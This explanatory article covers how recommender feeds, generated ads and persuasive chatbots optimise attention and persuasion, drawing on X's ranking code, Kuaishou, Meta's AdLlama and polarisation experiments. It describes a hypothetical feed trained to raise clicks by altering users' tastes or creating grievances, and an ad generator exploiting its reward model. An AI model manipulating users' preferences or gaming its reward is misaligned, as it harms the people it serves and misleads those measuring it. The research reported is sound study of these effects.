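# Using AI to optimise attention and persuasion in real time

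## What does it mean to optimise media in real time?

Optimising media means changing what people see, hear or read to improve a measured result, such as minutes watched or purchases made. Newspapers and broadcasters have long done this slowly, using circulation figures and audience surveys. An online platform can do it for each person, because the device that plays a video also records what the viewer does with it. Software can use that record to pick the next video within a fraction of a second. Social media feeds, online advertising and chatbots all work this way to some degree. Until recently, the software could only choose among items that already existed. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video, can also make a new item as it is needed. Researchers have also begun to combine clicks and viewing times with measurements of the body, such as where the eyes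 point.

### The attention economy

Herbert Simon, a psychologist and economist, set out the economic reasoning behind these systems in a 1969–70 symposium series, published in edited form as *Computers, communications, and the public interest* (Greenberger, 1971). His neighbours had bought a pair of rabbits, which bred until the neighbourhood was rich in rabbits and therefore poor in lettuce. Simon argued that information similarly consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

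Conversable Economist's *economics of information overload thoughts from herb simon* (2015) reprints extracts in which Simon argues that most of the burden of information falls on the recipient, since a newspaper takes time to read as well as money to buy. From this he drew the design rule that a new information system relieves an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out, and that a good one cuts the time a manager must spend receiving information.

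Advertising-funded platforms accept Simon's premise that attention is scarce but reverse the rule. Scarcity makes attention valuable, so a company that gathers it can sell it. The attention economy is the market in which companies compete for people's time and attention, mostly to sell advertising. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported that advertising brought in $196.2 billion of its $201.0 billion revenue in 2025, or about 98 per cent. About 3.58 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day that December.

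Advertising revenue equals the number of ads shown times the average price of an ad. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reports that in that quarter the number rose by 14 per cent on the year before and the price by 12 per cent. Together, these increases account, within rounding, for the 27 per cent growth in advertising revenue (1.14 × 1.12 is about 1.28). Longer visits raise the number of ads shown because people who scroll for longer pass more ads, though new users and more closely spaced ads raise it too. Better predictions of who will respond to which ad help to raise the price. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, described the business in the same two parts, as providing engaging experiences and then making money from the engagement.

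Engagement here means behaviour that companies measure and treat as a sign of interest, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Li credited better recommendations with most of a double-digit rise in time spent on Instagram. This is the company's own account to its investors, but it shows that the company is trying to increase time spent.

### The feedback loop

A platform optimises media in real time through a feedback loop. It shows a person something, measures the reaction, updates its estimate of what will work, and shows the next thing. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes such a loop in the advertising system of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. One program answers each request with a ranked list of ads in under a tenth of a second, then logs the circumstances and the user's response. Another program reads the logs, adjusts the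 ranking model, and sends it back to the first program.

"Update" can mean changing a model's input or changing the model itself. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters. Machine learning adjusts those numbers to fit data, instead of relying on rules written by a programmer. A recommender system uses such models to predict how a user will respond to each available item, then ranks the items by those predictions, often with a formula that weighs several of them against one another. Because its input includes the user's recent actions, the system can respond to a swipe without learning anything. It adds the swipe to the list of recent actions and, with the same parameters, selects a different video. Changing the parameters, by contrast, affects everyone the model serves.

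Training needs evidence of what worked, which is scarce because people click on few ads and buy from fewer, sometimes days later. Companies supplement this evidence with a reward model, which is trained to predict how well an output will score and then used to train another model. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Kuaishou system that makes video ads for predicted interests. Its measure of user feedback adds real clicks, likes and purchases to the engagement that the company's existing ranking models predict.

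Reinforcement learning is training that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a higher reward. In the version that Cheng and colleagues use, the model proposes several candidates for the same situation and the software compares their rewards:

A = (R − μ) / σ

R is the reward of one candidate, μ is the average for the group, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. If four candidates earn 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. The best candidate then has an advantage A of about +1.4, the worst about −1.4, and the other two zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the best more common and outputs like the worst rarer. Conveniently, nobody has to specify what made the best one good, but this also means the model will drift towards any mistake in the scoring. Kuaishou's system subtracts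 a penalty from the reward when a video falls below a set standard of quality or strays too far from the user's predicted interests.

These loops differ in their goal, the signal they measure, what they adjust, and their speed. The signal can be a swipe, a typed reply or a heartbeat. The loop can adjust the order of a feed, the wording of a message, the picture itself, or something a user would never notice. *CORAL* (2026) reports on a language model that repeatedly changes how a recommender divides its computing resources among its components. Engineers used to do this job, and people still supervised the loop. On two large social platforms, this raised engagement and made the service cheaper to run.

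### Three goals

Holding attention, prompting an action and changing an attitude are three different kinds of influence. Platforms log attention as time spent, and actions such as clicks, purchases or signatures as events. Attitude change is a shift in how far people say they agree with a position, usually relative to a control group. Logs of time and clicks don't record that shift, so measuring it requires asking people.

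Companies run A/B tests to learn whether a change to a system achieves its goal. They randomly assign users or advertisers to two versions of the system and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the versions. When Cheng and colleagues tested their video-making system on a platform with over 400 million daily users, it brought in 1.87 per cent more advertising revenue than a recommender that only selected existing videos.

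However, the A/B test compared whole systems, and the new system had several new parts. An intermediate version, which still selected existing videos but coded their content and style better, had already gained 0.90 per cent. Generated video and the new reward training together therefore account for only about half of the improvement. The test also measured only revenue, so it does not show whether viewers watched for longer or thought better of the products.

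Even two kinds of action, such as clicking and buying, can increase by different amounts. Meta told investors that one set of improvements to its advertising models raised clicks on Facebook ads by 8.3 per cent and conversions, the purchases or sign-ups advertisers want, by 15.7 per cent. The click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times an ad appeared) would have been a poor guide to the rise in conversions.

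The best evidence on how actions relate to attitudes comes from chatbots. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments. AI models talked with some of them for about seven minutes and tried to persuade them to support one of eight real petitions, while a control group talked with a model about something neutral. Anyone who wanted to sign had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. In the second experiment, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Percentage points are the difference between two percentages, so if 10 per cent of the control group had signed (an invented figure), 29.7 per cent of the other group would have, almost three times as many. Kuaishou's 1.87 per cent, by contrast, is a relative change, equivalent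 to 101.87 yuan instead of 100.

The conversations increased both signatures and stated support for the petitions. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinion most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in one experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the other, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With so few points to compare, a moderate relation is still possible.

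Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for producing signatures. Its gain in signatures was 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine every technique. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Supporters may need only a prompt to act, rather than the reasons a doubter may need. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also tests attitudes and action separately, comparing AI with professional fundraisers in one experiment on attitudes and another on gifts of real money.

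None of this shows that a persuasive chatbot can hold attention. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, and they suspect that getting anyone to engage at all may be the hard part outside a survey. A video feed, by contrast, may keep someone scrolling for an hour without changing any of their opinions.

### Four speeds

In a conversation with a chatbot, the feedback loop runs once per message. The person's reply becomes part of the model's input and shapes what the model writes next, while the model's parameters stay fixed. The petition conversations averaged 4.9 turns, so the model had about five chances to adjust. The combined strategy relied on these chances because the model chose among techniques during the conversation.

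In a feed, the loop runs once between each item and the next. Kuaishou's software needs less than a tenth of a second, so the loop's speed depends mainly on how often the viewer swipes. For someone who swipes every 15 seconds, it runs four times a minute.

Platforms traditionally retrain their models overnight, adjusting the parameters in one batch using a day of logs. Cheng and colleagues similarly use periodic updates on full batches of data for the parts of Kuaishou's newer system that write scripts and assemble videos, to keep training stable. According to *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising*, the company's ad recommender now trains continually on small batches and sends new parameters to the server as they become ready.

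Over the weeks of a campaign, an advertiser or a political party runs several messages, compares the results, drops the weak messages and commissions replacements. Meta now sells software that uses performance figures to make suggestions for the next round of ads. This shortens the process, but it still depends on enough people having seen the last round.

Optimisation can fairly be called "real time" when one person's reaction changes what that same person encounters next, while they are still there. Conversations and feeds work this way. Overnight retraining and campaigns do not, because reactions affect what people see the next day or month, and most of those people are not the ones who reacted. Continual training is a borderline case because the parameters change while the user is online, but one person's swipes are a tiny share of the data, and most of what that person notices probably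 comes from changes in the model's input. The distinction also matters for ethics, since the technologist Louis Rosenberg treats influence that adapts to its target in real time as a danger in its own right.

Generated video fits the term "real time" even less well. Kuaishou's newer system predicts a user's interests in about 100 milliseconds and writes a shot-by-shot script in about 2.5 seconds, but it then needs about 180 seconds to produce the video. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe it as running "nearline rather than in real time".

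### One viewer, three loops

Suppose a viewer, Marta, is watching a 20-second clip of someone straightening a bicycle wheel. An ordinary platform has selected the clip from videos that other people uploaded. Marta watches to the end and replays the last few seconds. The app adds both facts to her recent history, and the recommender ranks the available videos again and shows her a clip about brake pads. If nobody has filmed what she would like most, she gets the closest substitute. Her log also goes into the data for the next round of training, where it has very little influence.

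If the platform also has a generator like Kuaishou's, the first clip and the measurements are the same, but the system's prediction no longer has to point to an existing video. It can describe a new one, with a code for the subject (wheel repair) and another for the style (slow, close up, no music). The software looks for a match in a store of videos that the generator has already finished. If it finds one, Marta sees it at once, though the system made it earlier, perhaps for somebody else with similar tastes. If it finds nothing on the subject, she sees the closest video in the store, and the system adds the missing one to a queue to be generated. That video may be ready three minutes later, but Marta may have put her phone down by then, in which case the system keeps it for the next person whose prediction matches it.

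For the third round Marta wears a headset that records where she looks. She watches the same clip and touches nothing, so an ordinary app could record only that she finished it. The headset records that her eyes kept leaving the wheel for the red repair stand behind it. This measurement arrives while the clip is still playing, and she did not choose to supply it, since she has much less control over her glances than over her swipes. Glances are also harder to interpret. She may want a repair stand, she may be wondering what the object is, or the red may have caught her eye. A system designed to increase sales could assume she wants one and request a video ad for stands. With Kuaishou's generator she would still have to wait three minutes for the ad, because the loop can run only as fast as its slowest step, which here is making the video.

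## How does a feed learn what holds attention?

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its default feed, "For You", so outsiders can follow a post through it. X (2026) described the design in the documentation for a release in May. In August the company published far more of the code, including the weights it gives different user actions, as Slashdot reported. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August release whose author used AI to read the code, lists many of these settings. They show what the company rewards, but not what any one user will see, because the formula also uses predictions that depend on that user's history.

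### Finding candidates

Scoring every post each time someone opens the app would take too long, so the software first gathers a few thousand candidates. One program keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Another uses two models to search everyone else's posts. The first turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and the second does the same for each post. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and a high total means a close match.

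Suppose the lists had only two entries, roughly "bicycles" and "baking". Marta, who watched the wheel-straightening clip, might have the list (0.9, 0.1). A post about spokes with the list (0.8, 0.2) would then score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a post about sourdough with the list (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.18. In a real model the entries don't have such clear meanings. Training sets them so that users' lists tend to match those of the posts they reacted to. Even the miniature model that X released for outsiders to run uses lists of 256 numbers.

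Filters then discard duplicates, old posts, posts that Marta has already seen and anything from accounts she has blocked.

### Turning predictions into a score

For each remaining post, another model estimates how likely the user is to take each of many actions. X's May documentation lists 15 of them, from liking and replying to blocking the author. JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the August code, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots, and it takes the user's record of likes, replies and shares as input. X's engineers wrote that they had removed every hand-made measure of relevance, so the model has to learn relevance from engagement.

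The software then combines the predictions:

Score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Σ means adding up the results for all the actions. Suppose a like carries a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A is a photograph of a restored bicycle, and the model estimates a 20 per cent chance that Marta will like it and a 1 per cent chance that she will reply. Post B argues that cities should ban bicycles from main roads, and the model estimates a 5 per cent chance of each.

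A: 1 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30

B: 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.55

The feed shows post B first, although Marta is four times as likely to like post A. With these probabilities, B ranks first whenever a reply is weighted more than 3.75 times as heavily as a like. The formula has no term for whether the reply is friendly.

The ratio of ten is realistic. JOPR found a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply in the August code. According to a comment in the code, rare actions need larger weights because their predictions would otherwise barely affect the score. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular user will take the action, so the number of replies a post already has doesn't directly raise its score.

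Negative weights lower a post's score. In the August code, a report has a weight of −234, which is 468 times the size of the weight on a like. If the model put Marta's chance of reporting post B at one in a thousand, B's score would fall by 0.468 to about 0.08, well below A's. An infuriating post can therefore rise or sink depending on whether the model predicts that the viewer will argue with it or report it.

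The feed then adjusts each post's total score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and a third about 44 per cent, which stops one prolific account from filling the screen. Posts from strangers keep 75 per cent. If two people follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20, or 40 times the weight of a like. In the example, if Marta and post A's author follow each other, A scores 0.20 + 40 × 0.01 = 0.60 and beats B.

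The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at X choose the weights and keep changing them. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of each code release by an X user called Mick, reports that the weight for tapping "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. The December weight for a like was 0.708. If the weight for a reply was still 5, a reply would count about seven times as much as a like, and post B would still beat post A.

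People who post also adapt to the formula, for instance by ending every post with a question. X has responded by labelling posts that fish for replies. According to its description of the label, predicted replies no longer count towards these posts' ranking. Mick could not confirm that the rule was in effect, because one of the switches that control it is missing from the public code.

### Trying uncertain posts and retraining

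A feed that only showed the posts with the highest predicted scores would learn little about the others. If the model wrongly gives a new post a low score, few people see it, and the log doesn't record the likes that would correct the mistake. Engineers therefore reserve some space for posts with uncertain scores, a practice called exploration. In the August code, X's ranker can lift one post to about 15th or 16th place if it has fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. Each request returns about 35 posts, so a bad guess takes up little of the user's feed.

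The August code also contains a more elaborate method, called a multi-armed bandit, which X had switched off. The name refers to a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. For each little-seen post, the software works out a range of plausible like rates and draws one value at random from it. It then picks the post with the highest draw. Suppose one post has 45 likes from 900 viewers and another has none from 10. The true rate of the first is almost certainly close to 5 per cent. The second may be worthless, but a post that 15 per cent of people like would still get no likes from its first ten viewers about one time in five. The second post's range is therefore wide, and the software sometimes picks it. Each new viewer narrows the range, so a bad post soon stops being picked.

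The reactions then go into the next round of training. Each row of the log pairs a prediction with what the user did. If the model gave Marta a 5 per cent chance of replying and she replied, the usual training method pushes the prediction up in proportion to the error, 0.95. If she didn't reply, it pushes the prediction down in proportion to 0.05. If five of 100 similar cases end in a reply, the upward pushes total 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 and the downward pushes total 95 × 0.05 = 4.75, so the prediction stays at 5 per cent. With ten replies, it would rise. Kuaishou continually trains its advertising recommender this way.

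Training corrects the model only for the kinds of post people have seen, so exploration and retraining depend on each other. Training also counts a reply Marta enjoyed writing the same as one she regretted.

The feed does not always respond immediately to what a user does. X can store up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and, if the user refreshes the feed, reuse them instead of running the ranking model again. If Marta likes a post during those three minutes, her like may not affect the next screen she sees.

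### The gain from changing the user

X's formula adds up predicted reactions to one post. A company could instead train a system to maximise clicks over many posts, since users who keep coming back are worth more to the company. Reinforcement learning can do this, but the system can then also earn reward by changing what the user responds to.

Suppose that posts chosen to fit a user's present tastes get 0.3 clicks each on average, so ten of them get 3. Another kind of post gets only 0.1 clicks but changes the user's tastes so that later posts get 0.6 each, perhaps by creating a grievance about which the feed can show new material every day. Showing that post once, followed by nine that fit the new tastes, gets 0.1 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.5 clicks.

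A system that considers only the next click compares 0.3 with 0.1 and never shows the second kind of post. Counting two steps reverses the choice, because 0.1 + 0.6 is more than 0.3 + 0.3. Showing the second kind of post first does not have to change everyone. If the users it fails to change stay at 0.3, it gets more clicks over ten steps as long as it changes more than about 7 per cent of people.

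This can happen without the system having any theory of human psychology. Training makes sequences of posts that led to high totals more common, including any that worked by changing people. The change may be welcome. A music service could produce the same numbers by playing someone an unfamiliar jazz record, which loses a few seconds of listening but creates a lasting taste for jazz. A system that maximises clicks treats the contented jazz listener and the newly aggrieved user alike, because it can't tell them apart by their clicks.

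There is little evidence that deployed feeds pursue this strategy. X's published score for a post contains no term for the user's tastes next week, and the reinforcement learning behind Kuaishou's generated videos compares candidates for a single occasion. Longer-term effects could still enter indirectly. X's model predicts whether the user will follow the author, among other actions, and a follow changes the user's feed for as long as it lasts. Companies also use A/B tests to choose between versions of their systems. If a company keeps whichever version raises time spent over several weeks, it may end up with one that changes its users, even though no model in it was trained to optimise anything beyond the next post. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because clicks rise whether a feed learns a person's tastes or alters them.

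There is better evidence for a simpler loop, in which a user's angry reply to a post leads the feed to show them more posts like it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, who filled in a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. Posts from the accounts they followed reflected their values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values.

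Replies seem to explain much of the conflict. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that people mostly liked and reposted posts that agreed with their values but often replied to posts that did not. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, yet the algorithm appeared to learn disproportionately from them. The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media that the cause was unclear, and that X may carry more right-wing posts or Democrats may be more willing to argue with posts they dislike. Because Epstein and colleagues observed users without changing their feeds, they could not establish that the replies caused the later posts. A feed full of posts that conflict with a user's values also does not mean that those values have changed.

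Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely agreed with the study, writing that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to attract attention. Bier said a "15x boost" for replies to friends' posts had since cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. JOPR's account of the code describes a smaller boost of 15 points on top of the usual 5, or four times the normal weight. X treated the problem as a badly set weight, an explanation that doesn't require the system to have planned to make people angry.

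### What users say they want

Likes and replies are revealed preferences, which people show by what they do. Stated preferences are what they report when asked. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how much the two differ on Twitter (now X). Their audit was preregistered, meaning they published their analysis plan in advance. They compared the posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with a reverse-chronological baseline, which puts the newest posts first, and also asked users about the posts.

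The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected for them, which weakens the defence that a feed merely gives people what they want, at least for political posts.

When Milli and colleagues explored ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see, the feed contained fewer angry, partisan and hostile posts, but it risked reinforcing echo chambers, in which people mainly see views they already hold. For example, a user who gives low marks to every post from the other party would get a calmer feed with fewer of that party's views.

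These ratings record how people felt about particular posts when they saw them. To learn whether a ranking changes people over days or weeks, researchers have to alter the feed and measure its users afterwards.

### Changing one kind of post

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reordered people's X feeds without the platform's help. They recruited 1,256 American users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted each participant's For You feed as it loaded and sent it to a server, where a language model checked the political posts for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or partisan hostility, such as support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The software classed posts with at least four of these signs as polarising,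 moved them within the feed, and returned the feed to the browser. This process added about three seconds when the participant first opened the feed.

The study contained two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the software pushed polarising posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added polarising posts taken from other participants' feeds. Everyone saw their normal feed for three days. For the next seven days, the control groups continued to see their normal feed while the other participants saw the altered one.

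The researchers measured affective polarisation, or hostility towards people who support the other party, by asking participants to rate their feelings on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In an earlier preprint of the article, Piccardi and colleagues report that a week with fewer polarising posts made people 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group, and a week with more made them 2.48 degrees cooler. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, gives the published result as about two degrees in each direction. The researchers compared this with past trends, in which American partisans' feelings had cooled by roughly two degrees in three years.

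Two degrees out of 100 is a small change, though a large one for a week of reordered posts. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to nothing or twice the estimate. Most participants (74 per cent) reported no effect on their experience of X. The final survey came a day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

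In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer polarising posts also reported less anger, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and less sadness, by nearly 4 points. Among people who saw more of these posts, both emotions rose by similar amounts. By the final survey, Piccardi and colleagues could no longer detect a difference in emotions, although the difference in feelings towards the other party remained.

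The intervention had no statistically significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts. This suggests that a platform could demote such posts without losing much engagement, but a company would want stronger evidence. An experiment with 1,256 people could easily miss a loss of 0.90 per cent, the size of the revenue gain that Kuaishou's A/B test detected. Polarising posts also drew no more engagement than other political posts, but political posts as a whole drew more than non-political ones. A ranker that maximises engagement may therefore spread hostile political posts because it promotes political posts in general.

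Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a longer experiment with a similar result. It compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed users every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

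### Switching the whole algorithm on or off

Piccardi and colleagues changed one part of the feed, whereas Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the whole algorithm in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic For You feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

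Before the study, 76 per cent of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, because it switched the algorithm on for some people who had not been using it and off for some who had.

Switching on the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved political opinions to the right. Among the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. About 41 per cent of them lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. An index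 combining all the questions on policy and current news shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, which makes it less likely that the result came from chance differences on a few questions. The change appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions, even though about 3,800 people took part in that half of the study.

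Gauthier and colleagues traced the difference to the accounts that people followed. The algorithmic feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1 per cent against 14.6), more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations (11.3 per cent against 26.7). People who saw conservative activists' posts there began to follow them, and would still be following them if the algorithm were turned off. The researchers then compared both groups' chronological feeds, which show only followed accounts. Conservative accounts' share of posts was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60 per cent, among people who had switched to the algorithm.

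The study measures what X's algorithm did in 2023 but does not isolate the cause. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average, as one would expect from a system that ranks by engagement. The rightward tilt could come from engagement, the platform owner's priorities, or both.

### Why the Meta studies found nothing

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or political attitudes. Many readers took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little political effect.

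Meta's users already had algorithmic feeds, so the study could only test what happens when the algorithm is switched off. Gauthier and colleagues ran the same test on X and got the same null result, but they also found that switching the algorithm on changes opinions. Another possible explanation for the null results is that people keep following the accounts the algorithm introduced them to, so its influence continues after it is switched off and the test misses it.

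One weakness of this explanation is that the people who gained the algorithm had previously chosen to avoid it, and may be easier to sway than other users. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the two groups to match on such traits left the results intact, but it cannot adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control. X also differs from Facebook in that it attracts people who want politics and its algorithm favoured one side, so an experiment that switched on Facebook's algorithm might still have found a smaller effect.

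The results from X and Meta agree on one outcome. Neither switch between feeds on X changed party loyalty or affective polarisation, whereas Piccardi and colleagues did shift affective polarisation in a week. The most likely reason for the difference is the dose of hostile posts. Switching feeds changes the entertainment, news and politics together, and those other changes may mask the effects of hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues pushed the posts they expected to polarise people so far down the feed that exposure to them fell by about nine tenths, and left everything else alone. Their experiment also ran during a presidential campaign, when feelings about the other party may be easier to change than in the summer of 2023, when the X experiment took place.

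## What changes when the system generates the content?

A feed that only selects existing posts can measure each one directly, because every post it shows collects likes and replies. A new advertisement or video has no such record, so the system has to predict how people will react to it. A system that generates content also has many more options, since X's software ranks a few thousand candidate posts, whereas a language model can write more versions of one sentence than anybody could test. The most complete evidence on how this works comes from advertising, where companies can count clicks and revenue afterwards.

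### Ads that differ only in their words

Meta offers advertisers a tool called Text Generation. An advertiser writes an ad, a language model suggests other versions, and the advertiser chooses up to five to run. Advertisers can also edit or ignore the suggestions. Meta's delivery software then shows the best-performing versions more often. The first model behind the tool, released in November 2023, was trained to imitate a curated set of rewritten ads, some shortened and others turned into questions. Its training data didn't include which rewrites people clicked on.

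*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model, AdLlama, which Meta trained on clicks. To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers needed ads that differed only in their text. They found them in an older Meta tool that let advertisers submit several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same picture, title and target audience. Using only texts with at least 2,000 views, they built about 7 million pairs and labelled the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as better.

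From these pairs a reward model learned to give every text a score. Only the gap between two scores matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores of texts A and B, and e is about 2.718. Suppose a bicycle shop is choosing between "When did you last check your brakes?", which scores 1.2, and "Book your spring service today", which scores 0.8. The gap is 0.4 and e^−0.4 is about 0.67, so the formula gives the first text a 1 / 1.67, or 60 per cent, chance of getting the higher click-through rate. Equal scores give each text a 50 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring text 88 per cent. Training then corrects the scores in proportion to the error, as it does with a feed's predictions.

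Jiang and colleagues also tried the more obvious method of predicting each text's click-through rate, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

The reward model picked the winner in about 57 per cent of pairs it had not seen before, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Noise in the records limits how high this score can go. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1 and 3.3 per cent and each gets 2,000 views, the worse text will come out ahead roughly a third of the time, so even a perfect model would match the record for only about two thirds of such pairs. The older tool also directed more views to texts that were doing well, so the two texts in a pair may have reached somewhat different people.

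### Rewarding the writer

Meta then used reinforcement learning to train the language model on the reward model's scores. The training aimed to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average:

r(x, y) − β × drift − α × length

The advertiser's original text is x, the new version is y, and r is the reward model's score. The weights β and α set how much the two penalties count. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. If the starting model would write a text once in 1,000 tries and the new one writes it once in 100, the text has become ten times as likely and contributes the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3. The divergence averages these contributions over everything the new model writes.

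With invented weights of 0.1 for drift and 0.01 for length, a 40-word text with a score of 1.2 and a drift of 2.3 has a total of 1.2 − 0.23 − 0.40 = 0.57. A 70-word version with a score of 1.4 and the same drift has a total of 0.47, so training favours the shorter one. Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the model otherwise tended to write overly long texts.

The penalties did not fully stop the text generator from exploiting the reward model. As training went on, the reward kept rising, but after a certain point the texts became repetitive or irrelevant, a problem known as overoptimisation. It happens because the reward model is accurate only for texts like those it learned from, and with enough training the generator will find strange texts that the reward model overrates. The researchers therefore saved copies of the generator during training and chose one from before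 the decline, using a small number of human judgements and another reward model trained on different data.

A feed is less exposed to this kind of error. If X's ranker overrates a post, the post soon collects real reactions that contradict the prediction. As built, AdLlama did not respond to anyone in real time. It was trained entirely on past data, so no Facebook user saw its odder outputs during training, and clicks could not correct the reward model. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a single offline round and suggest feeding the results of generated ads back into training.

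### Ten weeks on Facebook

Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 American advertisers from February 16 to April 25, 2024. About half got AdLlama in their Text Generation tool, and the others got an improved version of the imitation model. Both were small language models with 7 billion parameters, built on Meta's Llama 2.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7 per cent higher, a rise from about 3.1 to 3.3 clicks per 100 views. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3 per cent of the time (p = 0.0296). The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a little under 1 to about 13 per cent. It adjusts for differences between advertisers, such as their past click-through rates. Without the adjustment, the rates were 3.04 and 3.44 per cent, a relative difference of 13 per cent.

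Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their ads, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, although they created no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers preferred AdLlama's suggestions. Some of the extra clicks may have come from the number of texts rather than their quality, because Meta's delivery software picks the best performers among an ad's versions and had more to choose from.

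The control group also had an AI model, so the test does not show how AdLlama compares with a human copywriter. Advertisers chose which of AdLlama's texts to run, and they probably rejected those that were wrong about the product or did not sound like them. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, measured clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. By this measure, an ad that attracts curious people who never buy would count as a success.

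### Beating human writers

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, that compared generated text with human work. A language model wrote titles for products on a large shopping platform, and shoppers saw either one of these or the existing title, written by a merchant or the platform.

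In their first attempt, Chen and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 pairs in which a generated title had beaten the human one, but the new model's titles beat human titles only 42.1 per cent of the time. They found two causes. Asking the model for more titles per product made it more likely that at least one would win, but the average title got worse and the titles grew more alike. Most products also had too few views for a reliable comparison. A model trained on products with at most 100 views picked the better title in 52.3 per cent of test pairs, barely above chance. A model trained on products with more than 500 views did so in 57.6 per cent, close to the figure for Meta's reward model.

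To get more varied titles, they gave the model a different successful ad to imitate each time. To reduce the effect of noise, they ran every comparison on two groups of shoppers with identical settings, and gave each pair of titles a training weight. A title that beat the human one by the widest margin for its product in both groups got full weight. A title with half that margin got half the weight, or a quarter if the result didn't repeat in the other group.

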